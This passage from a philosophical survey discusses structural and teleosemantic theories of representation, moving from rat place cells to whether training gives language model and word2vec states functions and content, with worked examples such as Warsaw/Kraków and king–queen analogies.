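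They imagine an experiment on a rat that has learned a maze. The experimenter alters the connections between the rat's place cells so that they match the maze less well, then measures how often the rat finds the food. If the rat relies on the match, its performance should fall in proportion to the distortion. The experiment is hypothetical, but it makes the claim testable.

The structure of the cells may explain which way the rat turns, but whether turning that way leads to food also depends on the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use this distinction to answer the objection that, because the experimenter changed only the cells, their structure must be the cause and similarity is unnecessary. Suppose the altered cells no longer match the first maze but do match a second one. The same alteration will make the rat worse at finding food in the first maze and better at finding it in the second.

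The reply works only if researchers can measure similarity without looking at success. If "similar" just meant "leads the rat to food", the claim that similarity causes success would be trivial. Comparing co-activation with distances in the maze provides an independent measure. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect success to increase with similarity only up to a point, because a map with every detail of the terrain would be slow to use, and a model that fits past observations too closely may predict new ones badly.

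### Exploited correspondence

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more specific account of use. Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) starts from the observation that many clear correspondences play no part in how a system uses its representations. In his later theory, Shea (2018), *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a correspondence can help to determine content only if the system exploits it. This involves two requirements:

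- **Causal sensitivity:** downstream processing responds to the relation between the internal states.
- **Relevance to success:** the match between this relation and a relation in the world helps to explain how the system succeeds at its task.

The first requirement excludes relations that have no effect on the system. If place cells differed slightly in hue, and cells for neighbouring places happened to have similar hues, similarity in hue would correspond to distance. But nothing in the rat's brain responds to the hue of a neuron, so the rat couldn't exploit this correspondence. Spike timing is a more realistic example. Shea notes in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* that two neurons may fire in close synchrony, but this makes no difference unless some other process can detect it. A brain may well be able to detect synchrony, so whether it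 matters has to be settled by experiment.

Bee dances show why it isn't enough for the system to respond to the individual states. A dance with more waggles represents nectar further away, so the relation "has more waggles than" corresponds to the relation "is further than". But a bee responds to the number of waggles in the dance it is watching and doesn't compare dances. Shea concludes that the dances represent distances, but that the relation between two dances doesn't represent anything.

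Artiga makes the same distinction with a map of Europe. A traveller going from Paris to Berlin relies on one dot standing for Paris and another for Berlin, but also on the dots' relative positions. A theory that requires only that the separate dots be used is much weaker, and critics have argued that ordinary detectors would then be structural representations too. Shea's first requirement is stronger because it concerns the relation between the states.

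The second requirement excludes the experimenter's floor plan. The rat finds the food because co-activation, to which its brain is sensitive, corresponds to distances in the maze. Co-activation also corresponds to distances on the plan, but the rat would find the food just as easily if the plan had never existed or contained a mistake.

### Planning a route

Place cells may be an example of exploited correspondence because they can also fire when the rat isn't in the places they stand for. When a rat sleeps or pauses before choosing a path, its place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes through the maze. Sequences that repeat earlier journeys are called replay.

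Suppose a rat is at location L1 and there is food at L6. One sequence of cells leads from L1 through L2 and L4 to L6, which takes three steps. Another leads through L3, L5 and L7, which takes four. If the steps are of similar length and the brain selects the shorter sequence, the rat will take the shorter route. On Shea's account, when the cell for L1 activates the cell for L2 during this process, the vehicle of representation is the relation of co-activation between the two cells, and its content is that L1 is near L2.

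The sequences alone don't show that the brain works in this way. Camp describes three systems that could all find the route:

- The first keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has travelled. It joins pairs into routes and counts the steps in each.
- The second replays sequences of cells, joins them into routes and compares how long they take.
- The third lets activity spread from the cell for the starting point through all the cells connected to it. When the activity reaches the cell for the goal, the system discards the dead ends and follows a route that remains.

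Shea (2021), in a reply to critics also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agrees that these differences matter. The first system may have used co-activation to compile its list, but it then relies on the list, so co-activation doesn't represent nearness. The second system relies on co-activation and the time each transition takes whenever it compares routes. Shea counts this as structural representation, but agrees with Camp that only the third system works like an ordinary map, where all relations between places are available at once.

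The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that there was little evidence that replay causes rats to navigate as they do. Shea cited newer evidence from humans that suggests replay has such a role, but accepted that it was not conclusive. The brain may instead rely on a "successor representation", which stores, for each place, how often the animal can expect to be in each other place soon afterwards. Shea thinks this would still involve representation, since the brain would still be computing with internal states to perform a task. But it would weaken the case that rats compare routes by comparing sequences of place cells. Replay is therefore a clear example of what exploiting a correspondence would involve, although it is less clear that rats do it.

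### How a map can be wrong

Suppose L2 and L4 are next to each other in a maze the rat has learned, and overnight the experimenter puts a wall between them. The next day, the cell for L2 still activates the cell for L4, and the rat plans a route that the wall blocks. The rat's map seems obviously wrong.

Correspondence alone can't explain why the cells misrepresent the changed maze. They still match the maze as it was the day before, and any other maze with that layout. If they represent whatever they match, they accurately represent one of those mazes instead of misrepresenting the current one. This is similar to the disjunction problem for correlation. A theory of content must therefore specify what a map is supposed to match independently of what it does match.

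A representation's target, as philosophers use the term, is the thing it is supposed to be about. If someone tries to find a hotel in Lyon with an accurate map of Marseille, the only problem with the map is that they are using it for the wrong city. In his later work, Cummins explained error as a mismatch between content and target. On his account, the structure of a representation determines its content, and the way the system uses it determines its target. Mamak and Miłkowski likewise separate the target from the content, which they define as the conditions that have to hold for the representation to be accurate.

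Rats could make the Lyon mistake, because they store separate maps for separate mazes. If a rat enters one maze and its brain activates the map of another, the map may be accurate about the maze where the rat learned it, but the rat is applying it to the wrong maze.

The wall is easier to describe on Shea's account. Each cell represents a place because its activity correlates with the rat being there as the rat moves around, and the system relies on this correlation. The relation between two cells represents that their places are near each other. The cells for L2 and L4 already represent those places, so their co-activation represents that the rat can easily get from one to the other, which is now false.

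Linking the cells to places also helps choose between the two pairings of cells with towns along the road. Both preserved the order of the towns equally well, one of them in reverse, so structure alone favored neither. If one cell at the end of the chain fires only in the northernmost town, the reversed pairing is excluded. But this extra information comes from a correlation rather than resemblance. For Cummins and for O'Brien and Opie, the system's use of the representation plays the corresponding role, and none of these accounts gets misrepresentation from resemblance alone.

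### Success at which task?

Even after all these restrictions, the rat's place cells may correspond to several relations in the maze. Suppose two places are 20 centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall, and the rat has to walk 3 metres to get from one to the other. If the cells for these places rarely activate each other, co-activation matches walking distance better than straight-line distance. Walking distance is also the relation that explains the rat's success in reaching food.

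Choosing between walking distance and travel time is harder. On level ground the shortest route is also the quickest, but a steep ramp can make the shortest route slower than walking round it. Suppose co-activation follows distance, and the rat takes the shorter but slower route over the ramp. It has succeeded if its task is to take the shortest route. But if its task is to reach the food as soon as possible, it has failed, and co-activation that matched travel time would have served it better. The task therefore determines what co-activation ought to match, and so whether the rat's map is at fault.

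Gładziejewski and Miłkowski derive the standard of success from the function of the larger mechanism, and they let researchers measure success in whatever way suits the function and the experiment. This is reasonable as a method, but the choice of measure can't also determine whether the map is right. If it did, an experimenter could change what the rats' place cells represent by switching from timing the rats to measuring the length of their routes.

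Shea says that the relevant successes are task functions. Roughly, these are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied conditions, and that some stabilising process, such as natural selection or learning, has helped to maintain. For Shea, the outcomes need not be good, since accurate representations can also help someone commit a stabbing. Robert Rupert objects that cognitive scientists explain many things besides success. Shea agrees that much of their work doesn't explicitly set out to explain success, but argues that correct representation and misrepresentation are particularly suited to explaining successes and failures.

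This gives the rat a task that doesn't depend on what the experimenter measures, because the task depends partly on the system's history. It also brings back the frog's problem, because the same history may have favoured short routes, quick arrivals and regular meals, each as a means to the next. A theory based on task functions has to determine which was the task.

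## Whether training gives a network's states functions

When a user asks for the capital of Poland, a language model that has learned only from text answers "Warsaw". The answer is true, and it is the word that people usually write after "the capital of Poland is". If the model's task is to give true answers, the internal state that leads to "Warsaw" may have the function of carrying information about Poland. If its task is only to continue text in the usual way, the state's function may have nothing to do with Poland. Theories that derive content from function therefore need an account of whether training can give a model a task and, if so, which one.

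### How a model learns to answer "Warsaw"

Engineers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its computations), whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on more text.

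This procedure never checks the model's answer against the facts about Poland. Suppose that in the training text, "the capital of Poland is" is followed by "Warsaw" 95 times out of 100 and by "Kraków" the other five. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent has an average loss of about 0.20, the lowest possible. A model that gives "Warsaw" 99.9 per cent and "Kraków" 0.1 per cent assigns a higher probability to the right answer, but its average loss is about 0.35.

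In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers from the model and choose the better one, often with instructions to favour answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide further changes to the language model's weights. Training can now penalise an answer because it is false.

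### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Teleosemanticists developed their definitions of function for living things, and the definitions fit gradient descent awkwardly. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, and a useful variant spreads because its owners leave more descendants. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, in which nothing reproduces. It also changes a weight because of the effect the change would have, before the change has had any effect. Nothing in the network therefore seems to meet Millikan's main condition for having a function, which is that an item exists because earlier items of its kind did something.

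The lack of reproduction is not a serious difficulty, because most learning doesn't involve reproduction either. Training Dretske's pigeon changes the connections in one brain. Anyone who agrees that this gives the pigeon's states a function can't deny functions to a network's states just because nothing in the network reproduces.

The point about effects that haven't happened yet applies only to a single step of training. A training run has many thousands of steps, and the network processes more text at each one. Later steps tend to preserve a state that earlier steps strengthened if it helps to predict "Warsaw", and to weaken it if it makes the predictions worse. A state that remains at the end of training is there partly because of what it did on earlier text, and historical theories define a function as an effect that explains why something persists.

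Philosophers who write about language models mostly rely on Shea's account of task functions, which explicitly covers learning. Williams explains that Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a behaviour: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the behaviour's contribution to an individual organism's survival. Of these, only natural selection requires reproduction. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that now produces it. Gradient descent is a form of learning from feedback, with the loss as the feedback.

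Training preserves a network's weights, whereas an activation lasts only as long as the computation that produces it. The activation for a sentence nobody has written before has no history of its own. It can still have a function, as a chameleon's new colour pattern can, because the mechanism that produced it has a history.

Training doesn't give every state a function, however. A network may contain states that made no difference to its loss, and these have no function, like the noise a heart makes. A researcher who finds a feature in a finished network therefore can't assume that it has a function. If removing the feature makes the network's predictions worse, that is some evidence that it has one. Removing it from copies of the network saved during training would provide better evidence, because it would show whether the feature was already useful while training was still shaping it.

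### When the capital moves to Kraków

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news gets little publicity at first, so most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word.

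On Shea's account, the model's training determines which description is right. Pre-training adjusted the weights according to which word came next, whether or not the text was true. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of predicting text, so "Warsaw" is a success. Feedback from people can select against false answers because they are false. A model that has also had this training can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure. The same answer, produced by the same internal process, could therefore be a mistake in one model but not in another.

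Harding avoids the question by stipulating the task, which has the same drawback as letting an experimenter's choice of measure decide whether the rat's map is right. In the Kraków case, a researcher will find an error in the model if the stipulated task is geography, but not if it is prediction.

The designers' intentions would be a less arbitrary standard, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind about the names in a chatbot's answers. Such a view is harder to extend to internal features. Designers may intend a chatbot to give true answers, but they usually have no intentions about a particular direction in one of its layers, and they may not know it exists.

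The whole model's task doesn't settle what each internal state represents either. Williams points out that a model whose only task is prediction could still use facts about the world as an intermediate step. To continue a story in which a character is bad at geography, it might start from the actual capital and then change it to a likely mistake. If an intermediate state had the function of matching actual capitals, it would be wrong after the capital's move to Kraków, even though the output "Warsaw" would still be a successful prediction. Alternatively, the model might rely only on how often words occur together, without any step that has the function of matching the facts.

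Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would alter the states in one layer to match either the actual capitals or the patterns of words more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. The experiment needs cases in which the two differ, such as "Australia", which probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria", which probably occurs with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Better performance would mean giving higher probabilities to the text that people actually write if the model had only pre-training, and giving more true answers if it had feedback training that rewarded truth.

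### The octopus and the text-only worry

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that learning from text alone can never connect a system to what the text is about. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, imitating the other. It may reply suitably when the islander mentions coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one.

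Bender and Koller asked whether such a system understands language, but Williams notes that the example raises the same difficulty for internal representations. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* expresses the worry by saying that a model trained purely on text has no information about the things its words stand for.

The main teleosemantic reply is *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière first circulated in 2023. They ask whether a model's states can be about things outside language without depending on how people interpret them. They argue that a state can be about something if it meets two conditions:

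- It carries information about that thing, through a suitable chain of causes.
- A history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

For the first condition, they argue that text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. A model's link to Warsaw depends on these writers, but many human thoughts depend on similar links. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. This reply assumes that human thoughts have content, which isn't circular as long as something other than language models explains how they get it.

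Williams doubts that the chain will be easy to specify, because people often use words for things that are absent, fictional or long past, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is less of a problem for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", which people write because of a lasting fact rather than anything near them. In any case, carrying information is easy, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the first condition is much easier to meet than the second. If the octopus fails to represent coconuts, it is more likely because it fails the second condition. It learned only from which signals followed which, so coconuts could affect its training only through the signals. If the islander had corrected it whenever its advice about coconuts turned out to be wrong, the case would be more like a chatbot's training on human feedback.

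### The case for feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it may perform by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They find the clearest evidence of ultimate functions in training on human preferences. In their simplified example, judges rank pairs of answers only by accuracy, and training changes the weights to make the more accurate answers more probable. This favours internal states that help to produce true answers, and these states come to have the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model doesn't have to be reliable, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

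The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this gives too much importance to a "relatively marginal procedure". Pre-training is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if the short stage after it determined whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness is a separate matter from whether its states have content. Simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive results without having any such states.

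This answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but a related difficulty remains. The state that leads to "Warsaw" probably formed during pre-training, and the judges may never have seen a question about Poland. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help produce true answers persist through the further training because they carry useful information. Selection can work by maintaining something that already exists. But a state can also persist because the further training never affected it, in which case feedback has given it no new function. Which of these happened is an empirical question about each state. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar limit when they restrict their conclusion to subjects for which the training emphasised accuracy.

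Judges can also reward only what they believe to be true, so their feedback connects the model's training to the facts indirectly, through their beliefs. In the Kraków case, judges who hadn't heard the news would prefer "Warsaw", and their feedback would strengthen a false answer. Given this history, the model's task can be described either as saying what is true or as saying what judges believe, and "Warsaw" is an error only on the first description. Matching the judges' beliefs is a means to being accurate, so the two descriptions form a chain like the one in the frog's case, and teleosemanticists who disagree about the frog will probably disagree here too.

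A network with a camera or a robotic body still needs the right kind of training for its states to acquire new functions. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction, such as to clean up a spilled drink, into steps that the robot can carry out. The designers didn't retrain the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body gave the model's states no new functions. Some newer systems are trained according to how well their actions work. A state in such a system could acquire the function of tracking where a sponge is without the training relying on anyone's opinion.

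### The case for prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes give states functions that concern the world. Their argument is about efficiency. If there are 200 countries and a thousand ways to state a country's capital, a model could memorise all 200,000 sentences, or store 200 country-capital pairs and combine them with a thousand patterns, which is 1,200 items in all. Pre-training should favour the second method, since it predicts more sentences with the same number of weights. The states that store the pairs would then persist because they track the facts behind the text.

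This is a good reason to expect a state that pairs Poland with Warsaw. It is a weaker reason to think that the state is about a country and a city, because a list of 200 pairs of words would save just as much space. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a list of capitals would become out of date, but a list of what people write, identical until then, would still be correct. Efficiency does not determine which of these lists the model had.

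The argument works better where strict rules connect the text to what it describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They expect prediction alone to be enough only in limited domains like this one.

They also appeal to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Some research suggests that the model does this by carrying out something like gradient descent while it processes the prompt. If the examples pair colour words with measurements of colours, success at the task depends on the colours. This process is harder to count as a history of selection, because the states it favours last only as long as the prompt. Training has preserved a general ability to adapt to new tasks rather than these particular states.

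### Cows that always stand on grass

Training is particularly poor at separating properties that always occur together in the data. Suppose engineers train a network to label photographs "cow" or "no cow", using 500 photographs of cows on grass and 500 of boats at sea. One feature in the network is active for all the cow photographs and none of the others. Both "cow" and "grass" describe its behaviour on these photographs perfectly.

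The engineers then try some new photographs and find that the feature responds to the grass:

| New photograph | Is the feature active? | If it represents cows | If it represents grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Empty meadow | Yes | False alarm | Correct |
| Cow on a beach | No | Miss | Correct |

The new photographs show what the feature responds to, but they played no part in training, so they can't have given it a function. On Neander's theory the feature represents grass, because training favoured sensitivity to grass and never made the network sensitive to cows. A theory based on what later layers require to succeed doesn't settle whether the feature represents cows or grass. Those layers use the feature to produce the label "cow", which might favour cows, but throughout training they succeeded only when grass was present too.

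People labelled the photographs "cow" because of the cows in them, not the grass, so there is good reason to call the output "cow" wrong for an empty meadow. But the internal feature isn't necessarily wrong, because later layers may be treating grass as a sign of cows.

Researchers have one advantage over biologists because engineers write down the loss and can see which facts it depends on, whereas nobody wrote down a goal for natural selection. Williams uses this to separate a continuation's likelihood from its truth. Likely continuations are often true, but pre-training changes the weights according to how likely they are, not whether they are true. However, the loss, like the labels, applies to the network's output and doesn't specify what any state inside the network should track to produce it.

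More varied data can also separate the properties. If ten of the cows stand on a beach, a network that responds only to grass will label 990 of the thousand photographs correctly, and training can still reduce its loss by making it respond to cows. Similarly, feedback can train a model to favor the truth over what people usually write only when the two differ. A judge who approves "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland rewards both, while one who rejects "Sydney" as the capital of Australia rewards only the truth.

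Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to solve this problem. They think traditional worries about whether content is determinate are misguided if theories of representation are scientific theories meant to explain how systems behave. That may be right when the candidate contents explain behaviour equally well. But the choice between "Poland's capital" and "the word people write" determines whether the answer "Warsaw" is an error in the Kraków case, and they bring in functions partly to explain error.

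They also suggest in their blog post that a model's contents may not match human concepts, because its training was so different from anything in human history. The feature in the photographs might represent a mixture of green texture and brown shapes that people have no word for. If so, the labels "cow" and "grass" would both be wrong, although each fits all the training photographs.

### Networks with no history

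A theory that bases functions on history must account for systems that have no history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a human being. This duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as a person would, but he is not a product of evolution and has never learned anything. Historical theories imply that his internal states represent nothing, at least at first.

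Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case, Swamp LLM. Engineers train one model normally, then initialize a second with random weights that by chance exactly match the trained model's. Both answer "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model's states are about Poland, because nothing in the second model's history makes some of its answers successes and others failures.

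They also consider a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as a model that was also trained on feedback. If prediction alone can give states functions, some of the pre-trained model's states represent things in the world, but any that would need feedback to acquire content do not.

Shea's account makes this easier to accept. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks Swampman's states can acquire content once he starts interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly expect that even brief further training would begin to give Swamp LLM's states functions.

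Such a coincidence will never happen in practice. Even for a network with only a hundred weights, each with a thousand possible values, the chance of drawing a particular set at random is one in 10³⁰⁰. But the example still matters for ordinary research, because every probe and intervention would give the same results on the two models. If history matters to content, then no experiment on a finished network can fully establish what its states represent, and researchers would also need to know how it was trained.

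Copies are much more common and cause little difficulty. A company that runs a chatbot loads the same weights onto many machines, and most of these copies were never trained themselves. But the copied weights are there because the originals did well in training, so on Millikan's definition the copies' states have the same functions as the originals' states.

Engineers also merge networks, for example by averaging the weights of two models that started from the same pre-trained model. If both models have a state that helps them name capitals, and the state survives the averaging, its history goes back through both. Averaging might also produce a state that neither model had. At first this state, like Swampman's, would have no history of selection. It could acquire a function if engineers tested several merged models and kept the one that worked best, and it worked best because of that state.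 This is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because the engineers choose among variants that already exist.

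## Word vectors and the capital-city offset

A theory of content is hard to apply to the state that leads a language model to output "Warsaw", because nobody can follow every step by which the model learned that state. Word2vec, introduced by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, is simple enough to follow completely. It learns a vector for each word, called the word's embedding, only from which words appear near which others.

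### How word2vec learns

The version discussed here, skip-gram with negative sampling, pairs each word in a text with the words around it. With a window of two words on each side, it pairs "Warsaw" in "the mayor of Warsaw met reporters" with "mayor", "of", "met" and "reporters". For each real pair, it also makes k invented pairs by keeping the first word and drawing the second at random from the text.

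Every word has two vectors, w for its appearances as the central word and c for its appearances as a context word. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)),

where the dot product w·c is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For each real pair, training adjusts the vectors to increase

ln σ(w·c) + k · E[ln σ(−w·c′)],

where c′ is the vector of a randomly drawn context word and E is the average over such draws. This quantity is larger when the model gives real pairs high probabilities and invented pairs low ones.

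In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out which vectors would be best. Suppose a text yields a million pairs. "Warsaw" is the central word in 1,000 of them, "Poland" is the context word in 2,000, and the two occur together in 50. If k is 5, the procedure makes 5,000 invented pairs for "Warsaw", and about 10 of these will contain "Poland". The pair therefore appears about 60 times in training, and 50 of these are real, so the model's best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 50/60. It gives this estimate when w·c is ln(50/10), or about 1.61.

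In general, the best value is

w·c = ln[ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − ln k,

where # counts real pairs and |D| is their total number. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Chance alone would put "Warsaw" and "Poland" together twice, so their PMI is ln 25, about 3.22, and subtracting ln 5 gives 1.61 again. If "banana" occurs near "Warsaw" exactly as often as chance predicts, the PMI is 0 and the best product is −1.61.

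This result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to take its best value. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words, although later work relaxed the assumptions. Levy and Goldberg used at most 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 189,533 words from English Wikipedia. With k at 5, their trained vectors missed the best value of the training objective by 39 per cent in 100 dimensions and 7 per cent in 1,000. Word vectors in practice are therefore a compressed, approximate record of PMI. Training also gives more weight to errors on common pairs than to errors on rare ones.

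If two worlds had different geography but the same text, word2vec would learn equally good vectors from either.

### What a word vector represents

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's, on which a representation's content depends on what its consumer, the system that uses it, needs. Mallory argues that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, and that they describe the contexts where words appear.

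Millikan's definitions might apply as follows to word2vec, the system with which Mallory began this project. The producer is the part of the network that looks up the vector for "Warsaw" during training. The consumer is the part that multiplies this vector by context vectors and estimates which word-context pairs came from the training text. Gradient descent adjusts the two parts together, much as natural selection shaped hens' calls and chicks' responses together.

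The consumer succeeds when it gives high probabilities to real pairs and low ones to invented pairs. Given a set of context vectors, it can do this for "Warsaw" only if its vector's products with them match how often "Warsaw" occurs with "Poland", "mayor" and other context words. The vector's descriptive content is therefore that "Warsaw" occurs in certain contexts at certain rates, and its directive content is to give those context words correspondingly high probabilities. Changes to the city itself would not affect the consumer's performance if people kept writing the same things about it.

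On this analysis a vector can be wrong, and the standard of correctness is more precise than in most other cases because a researcher can calculate the size of the error. If the vectors for "Warsaw" and "Poland" have a dot product of 3, the model gives the pair a probability of 95 per cent. If the counts support only 83 per cent, the vectors imply that the words occur together more often than they do.

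The analysis is less clear once training is over. Levy and Goldberg note that engineers typically ignore the context vectors, which were the original consumer, and use only the word vectors, for example to measure how similar two words are. The word vectors keep the functions they acquired in training but can also acquire new ones. Suppose an engineer connects them to a program that sorts film reviews, then continues to adjust both the vectors and the program. The new consumer's success depends on whether a word expresses praise, so the vectors may come to represent that as well.

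Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. One reason to do so is that rotating every vector in the same way changes every coordinate but none of the model's estimates. For example, the word vector (3, 1) and the context vector (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. A quarter-turn takes them to (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is also 5. A high first coordinate therefore means nothing by itself, although the whole vector, together with the context vectors, still fits one word's contexts.

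A direction can be a better candidate for representing a concept than a coordinate if we define it by its relation to the context vectors. Suppose that the context vectors for "parliament", "embassy" and "ministry" all point roughly the same way. Any word whose vector scores highly in that direction tends to occur near those three words. The embedding of "Warsaw" describes the contexts of one word, while the direction describes a kind of context that many words can share. On a consumer-based theory, the direction's content would be closer to "occurs near words about government" than to "capital city", because the consumer relied on that pattern of occurrence. A researcher might still reasonably label the direction "capital city".

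### Embeddings as icons

Finally, Mallory claims that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, which require changes in a representation to correspond systematically to changes in what it represents. In the bees' dance, adding waggles always corresponds to nectar being further away. Mallory argues that, similarly, transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents.

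Levy and Goldberg's equation shows how exact this correspondence can be. Suppose that adding a certain vector d to a word's embedding raises its product with the context vector for "parliament" by 0.69, which is ln 2. The new vector fits a word that occurs near "parliament" twice as often, relative to chance, as the original word does. Adding d doubles this rate whichever word we start with, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying rates of co-occurrence.

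This is a structural correspondence inside a teleosemantic theory, but Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether such correspondences explain anything substantive in Millikan's account. In word2vec's training, the consumer handles one word vector at a time and never compares the vector for "Poland" with the one for "Warsaw", much as a bee responds to a single dance without comparing it with others. On Shea's later account of exploited correspondence, the relation between the two vectors would represent nothing, because no processing is sensitive to it.

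### King, man, woman and queen

Researchers compare word vectors, although the consumer does not. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the standard example, in which researchers subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman". The closest vector to the result is the one for "queen". The same method works for some word endings, so "walker" minus "walk" plus "swim" gives "swimmer".

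PMI can explain why. Subtracting the PMI of "man" with some context word from the PMI of "king" with it leaves the logarithm of a ratio, namely how many times more often the context word appears near "king" than near "man". Adding the vector for "woman" applies that ratio to the contexts of "woman". With invented counts for every 10,000 context words, the arithmetic goes as follows:

| Context word | Near "man" | Near "king" | Near "woman" | Predicted for the answer |
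|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 2 | 100 | 3 | 150 |
| her | 50 | 40 | 300 | 240 |

"Throne" is 50 times as common near "king" as near "man", so it should also be 50 times as common near the answer to the analogy as near "woman", which makes "queen" a good candidate. *InfiniteWalk* credits Allen and colleagues with a more general explanation of such regularities, based on the geometry of PMI. Neither explanation depends on any facts about monarchs beyond how people write about them.

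The usual test of this arithmetic is also easier to pass than it sounds, because it excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose "king" is at (5, 1), "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 2) and "queen" at (5, 3.5). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (5, 2), which is closer to "king" than to "queen". But the test excludes "king", so "queen" is the nearest remaining word and counts as correct.

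Levy and Goldberg tested word vectors on about 19,000 analogy questions, some about grammar and others about facts such as capital cities. They scored candidate answers by multiplying similarities instead of adding vectors, which was then the most accurate method. This method answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly with the best word2vec vectors, and 66 per cent with a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values in which negative values were set to zero. On a separate set of purely grammatical questions, word2vec scored 63 per cent and the best such table 47. Much of the structure behind the analogies is therefore already in the word co-occurrence counts, and finding it doesn't require training a network.

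Researchers do the adding and subtracting in these tests. If a network added such vectors in its own processing, the offset between two words would be a better candidate for a representation.

### Turning countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence of this in several language models. The models they studied are transformers, which keep a running vector for each position in the text. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier words to this vector, and then a feed-forward step adds a vector that it computes from the running vector alone. The model normally converts the result into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. Merullo and colleagues applied this conversion after each layer to see which token was most probable at that point.

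In one experiment, GPT2-Medium, a model with 24 layers, received a question and answer about one country's capital, followed by the same question about Poland. In the middle layers, "Poland" became the top candidate for the answer. At layer 19, "Warsaw" replaced it and remained the top candidate through the final layer. The feed-forward step in layer 19 caused this switch by adding a vector.

To find out whether this vector would work elsewhere, they gave the model a meaningless repeating pattern of three random words followed by "China". The pattern made "China" the expected next word and contained no hint about capitals. They then replaced the feed-forward outputs in roughly the last six layers with the vector from the Polish question, and "Beijing" rose to the top. They used the same method with a vector that capitalises words and another that puts verbs in the past tense:

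| Change | Example | Right word came top | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | China → Beijing | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower to upper case | silver → Silver | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | abandon → abandoned | 7.8% | about 19% |

Williams, who uses this experiment as possible evidence of an exploited correspondence, correctly reports the 37 per cent figure for the main set of 248 countries and territories. The figure for American states and their capitals was 20 per cent. But he overstates the result when he describes the vector as producing an appropriate capital largely irrespective of the country, since the right capital came top in about one case in five. More often, the vector moved the capital up the list without putting it first. The capital's average rank improved from about 10th to about 3rd.

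Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involve countries that the training text seldom mentioned. Sometimes the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, a larger model, the effect on capitals was positive but weaker. The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations. GPT2-Medium correctly named a country's official language 71 per cent of the time, but its top prediction did not change from "Argentina" to "Spanish" as it had from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

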